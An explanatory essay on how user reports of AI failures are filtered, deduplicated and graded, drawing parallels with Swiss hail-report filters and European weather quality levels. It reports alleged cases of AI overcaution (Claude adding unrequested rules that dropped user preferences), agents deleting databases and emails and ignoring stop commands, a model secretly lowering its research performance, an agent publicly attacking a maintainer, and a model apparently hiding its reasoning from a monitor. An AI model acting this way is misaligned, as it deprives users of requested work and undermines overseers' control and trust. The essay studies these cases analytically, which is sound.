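# User Reports as Evidence of AI Model Failures: Filtering, Weighing and Estimating, with Lessons from Weather Services

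## How a model failure becomes a user report

A user report is a claim that a deployed AI model misbehaved, made by someone outside the developer's own testing. People send these claims to the developer, post them publicly, or submit them to an incident database, which is a public or official collection of reported AI harms and failures. Developers read user reports to find faults. Researchers and officials count them, hoping to learn whether the models in use are getting better or worse. Both uses need care because some reports are mistaken, exaggerated or invented, and many failures are never reported. Weather services have had similar problems with public reports of hail and tornadoes, and some of their solutions may also work for AI reports.

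### One complaint, from failure to count

In late November 2026 Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking startup Keeper, wrote on X that the AI model Claude had secretly rewritten his company's code (Faisal, 2026, *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*). He said Claude had added rules that treated skin tone as a protected field, against his engineers' instructions. He posted a test in which a member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important" and the system dropped the entire entry, including eye colour. Anthropic, which develops Claude, denied any sabotage.

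A failure is an occasion when a deployed model did something its developer or user did not intend and would want corrected. If Kozloski's account is right, Keeper had one, regardless of the merits of its app, which made some onlookers more uneasy than the model did, as Pearl reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026). Even in this one case, it is unclear how many failures there were. Claude's edits to the code could count as one failure, or each lost preference could count separately. Keeper found in its own evaluation that roughly 6.5 percent of the members who had written preferences about looks had lost them.

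Somebody then has to notice the failure. Keeper found the edits by running an audit with Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model. A company that never ran such an audit could have the same fault in its code and never report it. Silent failures tend to go unreported at this step, while a deleted database gets noticed within minutes. The problem grows as models do more unsupervised work, because they now produce more than any user could review (Breunig 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*).

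Users then assign blame, which adds claims about the cause to their account of what happened. Kozloski wrote of intentional sabotage. Responding to the wider run of complaints that week, Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus said that some looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Breunig gives a more mundane explanation, that developers build models to take initiative and users who dislike a model's choices see them as ineptitude or sabotage. In his own experiments, Claude had changed many variables between runs without telling him, because of an offhand remark, and he had had similar trouble with other developers' models.

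Users did have grounds for suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic had released a model, Fable 5, with safeguards that lowered its performance on some AI research without telling the user. The company later apologised, but screenshots of the old documentation were circulating again in November. Asking the model doesn't help either, because an angry user can get it to apologise even for a good choice. A screenshot of Claude admitting fault is therefore very weak evidence that it failed.

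A user can also be right that something is wrong and mistaken about what. In the spring of 2026 many people complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products built around the model:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour.
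- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Customers who called the models directly rather than through those products saw none of this. Users who said "the model has got worse" were therefore wrong about the cause, but a developer who dismissed their reports for that reason would have missed three real faults.

Only some people who notice a failure and blame the model report it. A chief executive with a grievance and a public account is more likely to do so than an engineer who quietly repairs the code. Other people's complaints can also prompt reports. Earlier in the same week, a developer named Pietro Schirano had accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research, and many users in a Reddit thread about his complaint said the same had happened to them. Some may have had real failures that they would otherwise not have reported,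 and others may have reinterpreted ordinary problems as sabotage, but the thread alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

A report does little good until it reaches someone who can investigate it, and at this stage the evidence is often lacking. Breunig had seen only "screenshots or hearsay" in the November dispute, with no full traces (step-by-step records of what the model did) and no experiment that others could repeat. Anthropic began investigating the spring complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problem. Meanwhile, users said the company's response left them feeling "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). A cancellation is also a kind of evidence, but it includes no description of the problem and is not counted as a report. Separate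 faults can also be grouped together once reports are received. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status record from September of that year, covers several in a single entry.

The last two links, classifying and counting, are easier to follow in an older case. In April 2026 a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 inside the programming tool Cursor, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists three reports as one incident and qualifies the deletion with "reportedly". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's monitor, has an AI-generated summary without the "reportedly" and attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. Anyone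 who relied on that entry alone would think the matter was settled.

Counting failures requires deduplication, which means merging several reports of one event so that it counts once. The AI Incident Database has five reports under one incident for a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a company's database. A tally of reports would therefore give the Replit case more weight than the PocketOS case only because people wrote more about it. Merging can also hide how common a fault is. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of a known incident instead of listing each separately, so a fault that affected a hundred companies in the same way might look like a single case.

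### Reports, failures and rates

Kozloski's 6.5 percent is unusual in a user report because it has a denominator, the number of uses, users or conversations needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. But it measures how far the damage spread inside one company. Estimating how often Claude makes such edits would require the number of coding sessions in which it could have made them, which Keeper cannot know.

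The quantity that most people want is the underlying failure rate, which is failures divided by all uses in which a failure could have happened, whether or not anyone reported them. What they usually have is a count of reports. The reporting rate, the share of real failures that lead to a report, connects the two. Leaving false reports aside, and assuming one report per failure:

reports = uses × underlying failure rate × reporting rate

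Suppose that in one month a model's use doubles, its developer makes it somewhat more reliable, and press coverage makes users a little more willing to complain.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (the denominator) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Underlying failure rate | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Failures | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Reporting rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 |

Reports double while the failure rate falls by a fifth. The number of failures rises from 5,000 to 8,000, which may be the figure that matters to someone planning a support desk, but this rise doesn't mean the model has become less reliable. Differences in the reporting rate between places, groups, times or kinds of failure are called reporting bias, and they can make counts misleading even when the denominator stays fixed.

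Some reports are false, meaning the failure did not happen as described. A false report is deliberate if the reporter knew this and mistaken if not. A developer or database operator might remove false reports with a plausibility filter, an automatic rule that discards reports inconsistent with other evidence or with how honest reporters behave. A filter's sensitivity is the share of true reports it keeps, and its specificity is the share of false reports it rejects.

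Suppose 100 false reports arrive in the second month along with the 200 true ones, and the filter has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent. It keeps 180 true reports and 30 false ones, so one in seven of the reports it keeps is false. Even a perfect filter would not recover the 7,800 failures that nobody reported.

### Where reports arrive, and with what evidence

How far anyone can check a report depends a good deal on the channel. In 2026 there are five main ones.

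- In-product feedback, such as the /feedback command in Claude Code, can carry a conversation identifier or the conversation itself. The developer can then go straight to the exchange in its own records. Outsiders see nothing.
- Support complaints come with an account attached but mostly consist of a description in the customer's own words, and staff may file them under the wrong heading. Anthropic believes that its March bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster than expected, which could easily pass for a billing matter.
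- Developer forums and issue trackers (public lists of known faults in a piece of software) attract the most technical reports, the best of which include a version number and the steps needed to reproduce the fault. Anthropic credits people who used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online with enabling it to find and fix the spring faults.
- Social media posts carry a share link, a screenshot, or nothing but the story.
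- Incident databases rest largely on press articles, which may in turn rest on a single post.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence common on social media, share links and screenshots. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the developer's site. It usually shows a long exchange, and users cannot doctor it. Screenshots can be doctored, but they can show work that an agent did outside any chat window, and the person posting them often explains what went wrong. Neither kind of evidence establishes why the model behaved as it did. The paper objects to incident databases because news coverage favours the novel, the emotive and the measurably harmful over technical faults, and because a report can take days, weeks or months to appear.

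### Hail, tornadoes and the missing radar

Weather services depend on the public to report hail because it is infrequent at any one place and very local. According to *Experiences with >50,000 Crowdsourced Hail Reports in Switzerland* (Barras, Hering and colleagues, 2019), hail falls only two or three times a year on a given square kilometre even in the worst-hit parts of the country, and a network of instruments dense enough to catch it would be very expensive. The Swiss weather office added a hail-reporting function to its app in May 2015 and had 59,020 reports by the end of October 2018. Tornadoes and serious model failures pose the same difficulty. Serious model failures are rare per use, scattered over private conversations, and often visible only to the user.

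The distortions are similar too. Swiss hail reports cluster where people live more than where hail falls. Radar shows a second peak of hail at night that is missing from the reports, most probably because people are indoors. ESSL's *Advice on using the European Severe Weather Database (ESWD)* warns that reporting rates differ between countries and hazards, and change over time, for reasons unrelated to the weather. A trend in the database is therefore not necessarily a climate trend. The unit of counting also varies, since a tornado gets one report but a hailstorm may get one from every settlement it hits.

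Meteorologists have it easier in one respect, because almost anyone can recognise hail, whereas it took an audit to find Keeper's missing preferences. But the main difference is that the Swiss system uses radar to estimate the probability of hail for every square kilometre of the country every five minutes, whether or not anyone is there. This gives the weather office an independent check, meaning evidence about an event that does not come from the report itself. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the developer's server logs, and outsiders have no comparable view of how people use a model or how often it fails.

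Outsiders have to use substitute measures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for cases of scheming and related behaviour. Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer or user does not share. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Greater use of AI agents might explain a good part of it, but the number of posts discussing scheming is a poor measure of how much people use agents.

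### Three positions

Developers and incident databases could filter public reports automatically, as the Swiss do with hail reports, and watch the trend in what remains. A more cautious approach is to count only confirmed reports, which is possible in the European weather database because each entry has a quality level showing how far it has been confirmed. Some would instead have the developer measure failures in its own records, which include the total number of interactions needed to calculate a failure rate, and use reports mainly as leads.

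Five questions divide these positions.

- Do users notice failures before the developer's own tests do? If they seldom do, public reports lose much of their value as a warning.
- Does the number of reports follow the number of failures closely enough for a trend to mean anything?
- Can a filter keep out deliberate false reports once people know how it works?
- Can anyone estimate the underlying failure rate, from reports or from the developer's records?
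- How much confirmation should a developer require before it acts, given that waiting also does harm when the report is true?

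## First position: filter public reports automatically and watch the trend

A developer or incident database operator that receives thousands of user reports can't investigate each one. The case for automatic filtering is that simple rules can remove the reports most likely to be wrong, and the rest may together be good enough to show whether failures are increasing, even if nobody would rely on any single report.

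This can work with a fairly poor filter. The number of reports that get through is:

kept reports = sensitivity × true reports + (1 − specificity) × false reports

Suppose true reports rise from 1,000 in one month to 1,500 in the next, and the filter has a sensitivity of only 60 percent. If it rejects every false report, it keeps 600 reports in the first month and 900 in the second. That is still a 50 percent rise, because the filter loses the same share of true reports each month. If 200 false reports also slip through each month, the totals become 800 and 1,100, and the apparent rise shrinks to about 38 percent, which is still a useful signal. The main danger is a change in the filter's sensitivity or in the number of false reports that slip through, because either could produce a trend when the number of true reports hasn't changed. Swiss meteorologists have tested their hail filters against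 other evidence, so hail is a good example of how much filtering can achieve.

### Hail reports in the Swiss weather app

The Swiss weather office gets many hail reports because many people already have its app. About 500,000 people used it on an average day, in a country of about eight million. The reporting button is on the animated radar map, one of the app's most popular pages. A user picks a hailstone size from a list of familiar objects, such as a coffee bean or a five-franc coin. The phone supplies the time and place unless the user changes them.

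Barras and colleagues set aside 17,739 reports of "no hail" and put the other 41,281 through five filters, all of which can run in real time.

| Filter | What it removes | Reports removed | Share of the 41,281 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Reports from outside the area that Swiss radar covers well | 479 | 1% |
| Duplicates | Repeats by one user with the same time, place and size | 724 | 2% |
| Delay | Reports sent more than 30 minutes from the stated time of the hail | 3,195 | 8% |
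| Radar echo | Reports with no radar echo of at least 35 dBZ nearby | 16,892 | 41% |
| User patterns | Reports from users who behave oddly | 327 | 1% |
| *Remaining* | | *19,664* | *48%* |

The region filter removes reports that the radar can't check, whether or not they are true. The duplicates filter mostly catches people who send the same report twice within a few seconds. The delay filter exists because someone who reports hail hours later may misremember its size or when it fell.

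The radar filter removes more than three times as many reports as the other four filters combined. Radar measures the strength of the echo from rain and hail in dBZ, and an echo of 35 dBZ indicates a convective cell, the kind of cloud that produces showers and thunderstorms. The filter removes a report if there was no such echo within 4 kilometres of it in the 15 minutes before or after the stated time. These margins allow for wind, which can carry hailstones 2 to 4 kilometres, and for users who get the time slightly wrong.

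The last filter is based on each user's behavior. For example, it removes reports from anyone who chooses both a very small size and the largest one within two minutes, or who reports more than three times in a day from different manually entered locations.

None of the five filters uses the number of people who reported the same hail. Many lone reports from thinly populated areas were plausible, and independent reports confirmed some of them. The radar filter identified several groups of implausible reports from towns. A rule that accepted grouped reports and rejected lone ones would have kept those implausible reports and discarded many plausible ones.

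Barras and colleagues then compared the remaining reports with other evidence. The weather office had a few automatic hail sensors, which by then had recorded only eight events. In the three with hailstones more than 20 millimetres across, nearby app reports mostly gave sizes equal to or larger than those the sensors measured. The researchers could also match app reports with 25 entries in the European weather database, and for 21 of them at least one app user had reported the same size. Reported sizes also rose with radar estimates of hail size, except in the largest category, which probably still contained jokes. These samples are small, but the researchers concluded that, outside the largest category, too few false reports remained to affect their statistics substantially.

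The eight sensor events are far more precise than app reports, in which people choose a coin from a list to show the hail's size, but they are too few to describe hail across a whole country. Barras and colleagues had many more app reports to work with. They compared 16,570 filtered reports, all sent under the app's original list of sizes, with the radar's hail estimates. Of the reports sent between May and September, 38 percent came from places where the radar's estimate gave no chance of hail. In 43 percent of those cases, there was a storm echo nearby, but it was too weak to meet the 45 dBZ that the estimate requires. Barras and colleagues inferred that this requirement was probably too strict.

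### Clustering as a substitute for radar

Using those reports to criticise the radar is problematic because they were selected partly with radar data. If hail fell where the radar detected no storm, the filter would have discarded the reports that could prove it. Kopp, Hering and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of weather-radar-based hail metrics with crowdsourced observations from Switzerland*, therefore wanted a filter that did not use radar. By October 2023 the app had collected more than 250,000 reports, enough to check them against each other.

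Kopp and colleagues' filter links two reports if they are close in both space and time, and keeps a linked group only if it contains at least five reports. They tried three definitions of "close": 8 kilometres and 8 minutes, 12 and 12, and 16 and 16. Each corresponds to a storm moving at 60 kilometres an hour. They chose the minimum of five by judgement, because five people independently reporting hail seemed convincing enough and requiring ten or more proved too restrictive for the number of users.

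The clustering filter and the radar filter agreed on 87 percent of reports at the tightest setting and 96 percent at the loosest. Those figures are a little flattering, since both filters keep most reports and would often agree by luck. The storms of 20 June 2021, when users sent 4,164 reports, give a better idea of how much the agreement means:

| | Radar filter keeps | Radar filter removes |
|---|---|---|
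| **Clustering filter keeps** | 3,321 | 124 |
| **Clustering filter removes** | 162 | 557 |

The filters agreed on 93 percent of that day's reports. Two unrelated filters that kept the same shares of reports would have agreed on about 72 percent. This is good evidence that reports alone, if there are enough of them, can do much of what the radar does.

The 124 reports that only the clustering filter kept show one way it fails. They came from places with no storm echo nearby, so Kopp and colleagues consider them likely errors or jokes. Most probably passed the filter because they happened to be near correct reports.

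Clustering also works only where enough people are reporting. A farmer's correct report of hail in an empty valley will usually fail the test, yet Barras and colleagues had taken care to keep such lone reports. Kopp and colleagues limited their study to densely populated regions, daylight hours and the period after August 2020, when the reporting button was easy to find.

Many people can make the same mistake, which is a more serious weakness for anyone hoping to use clustering elsewhere. On spring days with many reports and no hail signal on the radar, users' photographs mostly showed sleet or soft ice pellets. People who all mistake sleet for hail form a cluster as easily as people who are right. Kopp and colleagues avoided this by studying only June to August, and they acknowledge that clustering depends on most people reporting correctly.

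With those precautions, the reports were good enough to correct the existing Swiss formula, which gives a 100 percent probability of hail once strong radar echoes reach 5.8 kilometres above the freezing level. Kopp and colleagues fitted a curve to filtered reports from around Zurich, and it gives roughly 75 percent at that height. Some of the gap may be hail that nobody reported, even in a city, but they recommend recalibrating the formula.

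The quality of incoming reports also changed over time. The filters removed 52 percent of the reports from 2015 to 2018, while radar-based filtering removed about 14 percent of the summer reports from populated regions between 2020 and 2023. Much of this difference is probably because the second figure leaves out winter, when most reports of very large hail are implausible. Even so, a raw count would have mixed very different proportions of good and bad reports.

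### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds incidents

The closest AI equivalent of the Swiss system is the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its prototype, which searches posts on X and counts "scheming-related" incidents. In these, a model acts against the intentions of its user or developer, or conceals what it is doing. An agent that deletes files it was told to leave alone can therefore qualify without any sign of a hidden plan.

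The search looks for posts that mention AI (for example, by naming a model or a company), contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The scheming vocabulary has 175 base terms, from technical ones such as "reward hacking" to everyday words such as "delete" and "lie", and more than 1,000 terms once variations are included. The alarm terms include "yikes" and the skull emoji. The search collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

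Most of the posts were irrelevant, as expected from a search for skull emojis. A fast, cheap language model then rated each post's risk signal as none, low, medium or high. The researchers told it to include borderline posts because a more careful model would read the posts that passed. The first model removed 94.6 percent of the posts and left 183,420.

Claude Opus 4.6 then read each of these posts, including any text in the images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The table condenses the scoring rubric and gives the number of incidents at each level after duplicates were merged.

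| Score | What the post contains | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or a joke, advertisement or hypothetical | – |
| 1 | An ordinary error, a misunderstanding or deliberate misuse by the user | – |
| 2 | A relevant claim with no evidence | – |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is at least as likely | – |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour with incomplete evidence, or an ordinary explanation that remains plausible | – |
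| 5 | Clear evidence that favours a scheming-related explanation, though it may be partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

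The prompt is conservative. The model must choose the lower score when it is unsure between two, and assume an ordinary error when it is unsure whether a case is scheming. It must also discount common sources of false alarms, such as made-up facts, refusals the developer intended, complaints about political bias, and conversations in which a user has drawn a chatbot into role-play about being conscious. A post without a transcript should score 0, though at least one published example had an email exchange as its evidence.

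A post counts if it scores 5 or more. Of the posts Claude read, 895 did, or about one in 200. Jake Kozloski's complaint about the code at Keeper might not have been among them. The search would have missed it unless he attached an image or a share link. Even if the search had found it, a conservative scorer could reasonably have given it a 4, since "overcaution" is a plausible ordinary explanation.

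Three quarters of the counted incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 5 to 6 would have cut the count from 698 to 182. The choice of threshold matters less for the trend, provided the model applies the same standard every month.

The only incident to score 8 began when an AI agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no request for such a post. The strongest case in the collection therefore also has a good deal of evidence from outside the original post.

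### Merging posts about the same event

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one case, in which an agent deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop. The researchers merged such duplicates in three stages.

1. They compared the short summaries that Claude had written of each post and grouped those with similar wording. This reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups.
2. They merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if all the posts fell within 60 days and the summaries had at least a slight resemblance. This catches people who describe one event in very different words, and it left 690 groups.
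3. They reviewed every group of three or more posts and corrected the obvious mistakes, which brought the total to 698.

The second stage can merge unrelated reports by chaining. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even when A and C are unrelated. Between December and March, six unrelated users lost data to Claude, in cases ranging from a deleted database to an emptied downloads folder. The second stage merged these cases into one incident, and the review separated them. No one reviewed groups of two posts, so some false merges probably remain there.

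The corrections introduced new errors. The review split five posts about the coding platform Replit into five incidents. According to the study's appendix, however, one is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents, another is a later report of a database deletion already in the group, and a third is a follow-up to a codebase deletion also in the group. The database deletion looks very much like the well-known July 2025 case, which happened three months before the study period began. The appendix also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for "manual review", so it is unclear how much of this checking a person did.

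These mistakes are too small to change the main finding. Stopping after the first stage, at 809 groups, would have made the total only 16 percent higher, and errors of that size could hardly produce a fivefold rise.

Databases can disagree much more than this about what to count. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor works from news articles that a commercial platform, Event Registry, groups by event. The Observatory had collected more than 300 incidents for July 2026. When newspapers covered those figures, the monitor turned the coverage into a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, and labelled it an AI incident.

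### Testing the scoring model against people

The whole count depends on Claude's scores, so the researchers tested them on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post with the same rubric, and the researchers took the average as the human consensus. When the experts differed by more than two points, they instead discussed the post until they converged. Nine language models then scored every post three times.

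The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It penalises large differences much more than small ones. The kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine models, and was also the most consistent, with 0.98 between its own runs. Averaging its scores with those of another model did not help, so the researchers used Opus alone.

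Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as exceeding human agreement. The numbers support that description, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's alone and so easier for any reasonable scorer to match. The test set also differed from the posts Claude scores in practice. The researchers selected it to include examples of every behaviour they were looking for, whereas only one in 200 posts in the real stream passes, and at that ratio even rare scoring errors could affect the total.

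More fundamentally, the experts and the models saw only the same posts. The test is decent evidence that Claude reads a post much as an expert would, but a convincing fake would fool both. The Swiss researchers could compare their filtered reports with hail sensors, but the Observatory has no equivalent check.

### The rise in incidents

The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study, about two a day, and 319 in the last 32 days, about ten a day. In the 88 days between, it found 314, or between three and four a day. The increase was therefore uneven, and most of it came after early February.

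The researchers checked whether people were simply complaining more about AI. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold, while the share of pre-screened posts that scored 5 or more roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The upward trend was still clear in a statistical model that allowed for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI. The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents or changes in what people choose to post.

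The Observatory has since recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), which drew on findings the Observatory had shared with the Guardian. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an unsigned summary, gives the most precise figures, with 306 incidents in July, an increase of 94 percent, and a running total of 1,664. That increase implies about 158 incidents in June.

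The daily rates make the July figure less dramatic than the headlines:

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 13 November 2025 – 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | about 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July may well have been a record for a calendar month, since the 319 earlier incidents were split between February and March. But its daily rate was about the same as five months earlier. If the Observatory's method has not changed, the doubling between June and July was a return to an earlier level. A monthly count like this can evidently halve and double again within half a year, so two neighbouring months are a poor guide to the trend.

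Even in the quieter months, the Observatory found many more cases than the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents in May, June and July. The Observatory found about 464 in June and July alone, all within one family of behaviour. In the original study period, the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the Observatory's cases. These are the strongest figures in favour of automatic filtering, because a system that waited for journalists or human editors would have had far fewer cases.

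The Observatory expects its own figures to be too low because it relies on people posting on X. Most of the cases in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

### Swiss filters and their AI counterparts

Some of the Swiss filters have close relatives in the Observatory, while others have none.

| Swiss filter | Counterpart in the Observatory | How they differ |
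|---|---|---|
| Region covered by radar | Only posts with an image or share link | Both leave out reports that would be hard to check |
| Duplicates | Three-stage merging | The Swiss keep reports of one storm from different people; the Observatory merges them |
| Delay over 30 minutes | None | An old case can count as a new one, as seems to have happened with Replit |
| Radar echo | None | Claude judges plausibility from the post itself |
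| User patterns | Exclusion of jokes, advertisements and role-play | Claude sees one post at a time and can't consider what else its author has posted |
| Clusters of five reports | None | Most AI failures have only one witness |

The missing radar matters most. Without it, the other four Swiss filters would have removed only about 11 percent of the hail reports, and nearly half of the rest would have been reports that the weather office now considers implausible. Most of these gave a sensible time and place, came from users who had done nothing odd, and were implausible only because there was no storm.

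The Observatory is much stricter than those four filters, since it rejects more than 99 percent of the posts that reach Claude. A screenshot of a long exchange also contains far more detail than a tap on a picture of a coin in the weather app, and a careful reader can find inconsistencies in it. But strict filtering doesn't replace an independent check, because everything Claude knows about the event comes from the person who posted the screenshot.

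Kopp and colleagues showed that clustering weather reports can nearly match the radar. It works because five people in different places have each seen the same storm. Clustering is less promising as a substitute for radar when the reports are about AI failures, because when an agent deletes someone's emails, usually only one person sees it happen. The 112 posts about that case were mostly retellings that added no evidence, so the Observatory is right to merge them.

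Clustering could work for AI failures that affect many customers at once, as each of the three faults in Anthropic's products did in the spring of 2026. If five users of the same version described the same symptom within a day, their reports would be much like hail reports from five neighbours, with the software version taking the place of the location. The developer would need to know which version each person was using, and the reports would have to be independent. Replies in a thread about sabotage would not count, because everyone there has read the original complaint, and people who share an expectation may make the same mistake, like the users who reported sleet as hail.

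### What the researchers think the method can show

Shaffer Shane and colleagues make fairly modest claims for their method. They compare it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in Britain can report side effects of medicines to the regulator. No one can confirm that every report is accurate, but the regulator still learns a lot from the reports as a whole.

In their view, the Observatory can show that a behaviour known from laboratory experiments also occurs in ordinary use. It can also find behaviours that no one has yet studied, such as models wrongly concluding that they are being tested and adjusting their answers to suit. They also expect it to reveal trends and sudden spikes quickly. The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas an automated search of public posts could flag one within minutes.

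These uses need different things from the data. A trend can still be useful when a fair number of the reports are false, as the arithmetic at the start showed. Proving that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory takes only one case, but it has to be real, and many unvetted reports don't help if each is doubtful. One of the study's more striking examples is a screenshot that appears to show Claude trying to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises it for users. The researchers say they can't verify it and treat it as an idea for future experiments.

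They also acknowledge the method's limits. Without the denominator, it can't show how often a behaviour occurs or whether one model is more inclined to scheme than another. Its sources are people who use X, many of them technology professionals, and it misses developers whose employers forbid them to share transcripts. The evidence for some incidents is mainly the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour.

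The most damaging incidents are often the hardest to interpret. Agents in the collection deleted production databases, and one caused a 13-hour outage of Amazon's cloud infrastructure. These incidents could all have come from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming. The difference matters a great deal when counting cases of scheming, though someone who wants to know whether AI agents are safe to use may not care much about it.

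For these reasons, the researchers want others to combine their counts with laboratory experiments, reports to regulators and monitoring data from the developers. Where an individual case matters, they suggest contacting the person who posted it. Nobody could do that for 183,420 posts, but it would be feasible for the 30 incidents that scored 7 or more.

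## Second position: count only confirmed reports

In the earlier filtering example, a 50 percent rise in true reports raised the filtered total from 800 to 1,100. The totals would be the same if true reports stayed at 1,000 a month and the false reports passing the filter rose from 200 to 500. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell whether the model got worse or more users filed mistaken reports.

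The alternative is to check reports individually and count only the confirmed ones. The count is then a minimum, however many false reports arrived. A developer can't easily dismiss it, and the checking turns up details that engineers need for a repair. The obvious drawback is that the count is small. Of the Loss of Control Observatory's 698 incidents, 668 scored below 7, the level at which the evidence should be strong and verifiable. Discarding them all would waste a lot of information, so the best version of this position is to keep the unconfirmed reports and label each one to show how thoroughly it has been checked. The European Severe Weather Database has such a scheme.

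### The European quality levels

The European Severe Storms Laboratory (ESSL) runs the database and accepts reports from the public. Groenemeijer, Renko and Strommer (2026), in *ESWD data format specification*, define four labels:

| Level | Meaning | Who may assign it |
|---|---|---|
| QC0 | As received, from a source of unknown reliability | Nobody; the check is still to come |
| QC0+ | Plausible, given the weather in that area at that time | ESSL, national weather services, trusted volunteer networks, trusted individual volunteers |
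| QC1 | A reliable source has confirmed it | The same four |
| QC2 | An expert has also studied the event in depth, usually with a visit to the site | ESSL and national weather services |

ESSL's *ESWD Quality Control* limits storage of unchecked reports (QC0) to a short period, typically not much more than a week after submission. The first check removes what ESSL calls "easily detectable rubbish". ESSL considers events that pass this check (QC0+) very likely to have occurred and treats only their details, such as the exact time or place, as uncertain.

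Reliability improves most between QC0+ and QC1. QC2 reports are no better validated than QC1 reports, although they may contain more information. For statistics, ESSL suggests using reports at QC1 and above, but allows cautious use of QC0+ reports for some purposes.

The levels measure only reliability. A stranger's report starts at QC0 even if every field is filled in. The reporter or checker uses separate fields to give a margin of error for the time (from one minute to six months) and the place (from one kilometre to more than a hundred). It can therefore be certain that a tornado happened even if its exact date is unknown.

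### Reliable sources and trained spotters

ESSL's diagram *ESWD Quality control* gives two examples of a reliable source: conclusive photos or video with an accurate time and location, and a report from a certified storm spotter. These spotters are volunteers who have learned to recognise severe weather and report it to meteorologists.

Unlike a photograph, a certificate is evidence about the person reporting, not the event. ESSL also relies on evidence about the person when it signs written agreements with volunteer networks and individual observers, whose reports then go straight to QC1. This saves a great deal of checking because ESSL assesses each observer once instead of assessing every report, but a trusted observer's mistakes also go straight to QC1.

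Training matters most when many people make the same error. Swiss app users who mistook sleet for hail agreed with one another, and a report from one person who knew the difference would have been more useful than all of theirs. Few users of AI models have comparable training, and most have never seen a trace of what their model did.

### Grading the complaint from Keeper

Jake Kozloski's complaint about Claude shows how the European levels might work for AI. It would have entered a database at QC0 when he posted it on X. His name and company were public, but he was a party to the dispute and had no track record as a reporter.

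To reach QC0+, the complaint would have to fit the circumstances. A checker would ask which model and tool Keeper was using, whether the tool could edit the code in question, and whether other customers had described similar edits. The complaint probably reaches QC0+, because Anthropic had said that some complaints that week looked like "overcaution" and Keeper had a specific figure for the damage.

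QC1 is harder to reach. Kozloski's posted test is decent evidence that the app dropped a member's preferences, but it doesn't show who wrote the rule. A checker would need the code's version history, with the date of the edit, and a trace of the session in which Claude made it, including the engineers' instructions. The trace would serve the same purpose as a photograph with a time and place in a weather report. Without a full trace, the complaint would stay at QC0+, and Breunig had seen none in the November dispute. Anthropic might be able to confirm the complaint from its own records, but it is the accused party. Weather services don't have this conflict of interest when they confirm hail reports.

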